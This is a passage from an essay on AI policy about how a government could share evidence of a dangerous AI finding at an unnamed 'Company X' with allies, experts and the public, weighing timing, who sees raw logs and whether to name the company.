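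The versions can come out on different days. Allied governments should get theirs first, even if only by a few days, so that a minister doesn't learn of the warning from a journalist. Experts will need much longer to check the raw data. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, and a public summary held back for a similar check could be out of date when it appeared. The government could publish sooner and say plainly that the check was still under way.

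Company X would have to consent to this arrangement, but it might prefer it to the alternatives. Its logs would go to perhaps five people, and the public would learn little more than OpenAI already publishes about itself. The company's name would be harder to protect, because if the summary omitted it, investors and reporters would try to guess the laboratory and might pick the wrong one.

The hardest choice is who should see the raw data. To convince its most sceptical ally, the state sharing the evidence would have to show the data to that ally's own expert, whom the sharing state's security officials would be most reluctant to admit. The United States would naturally choose British experts, because it trusts them most. In 2021, however, France was the ally that needed persuading, and it never saw the sources. Britain needed no persuading because it had helped to collect the intelligence.
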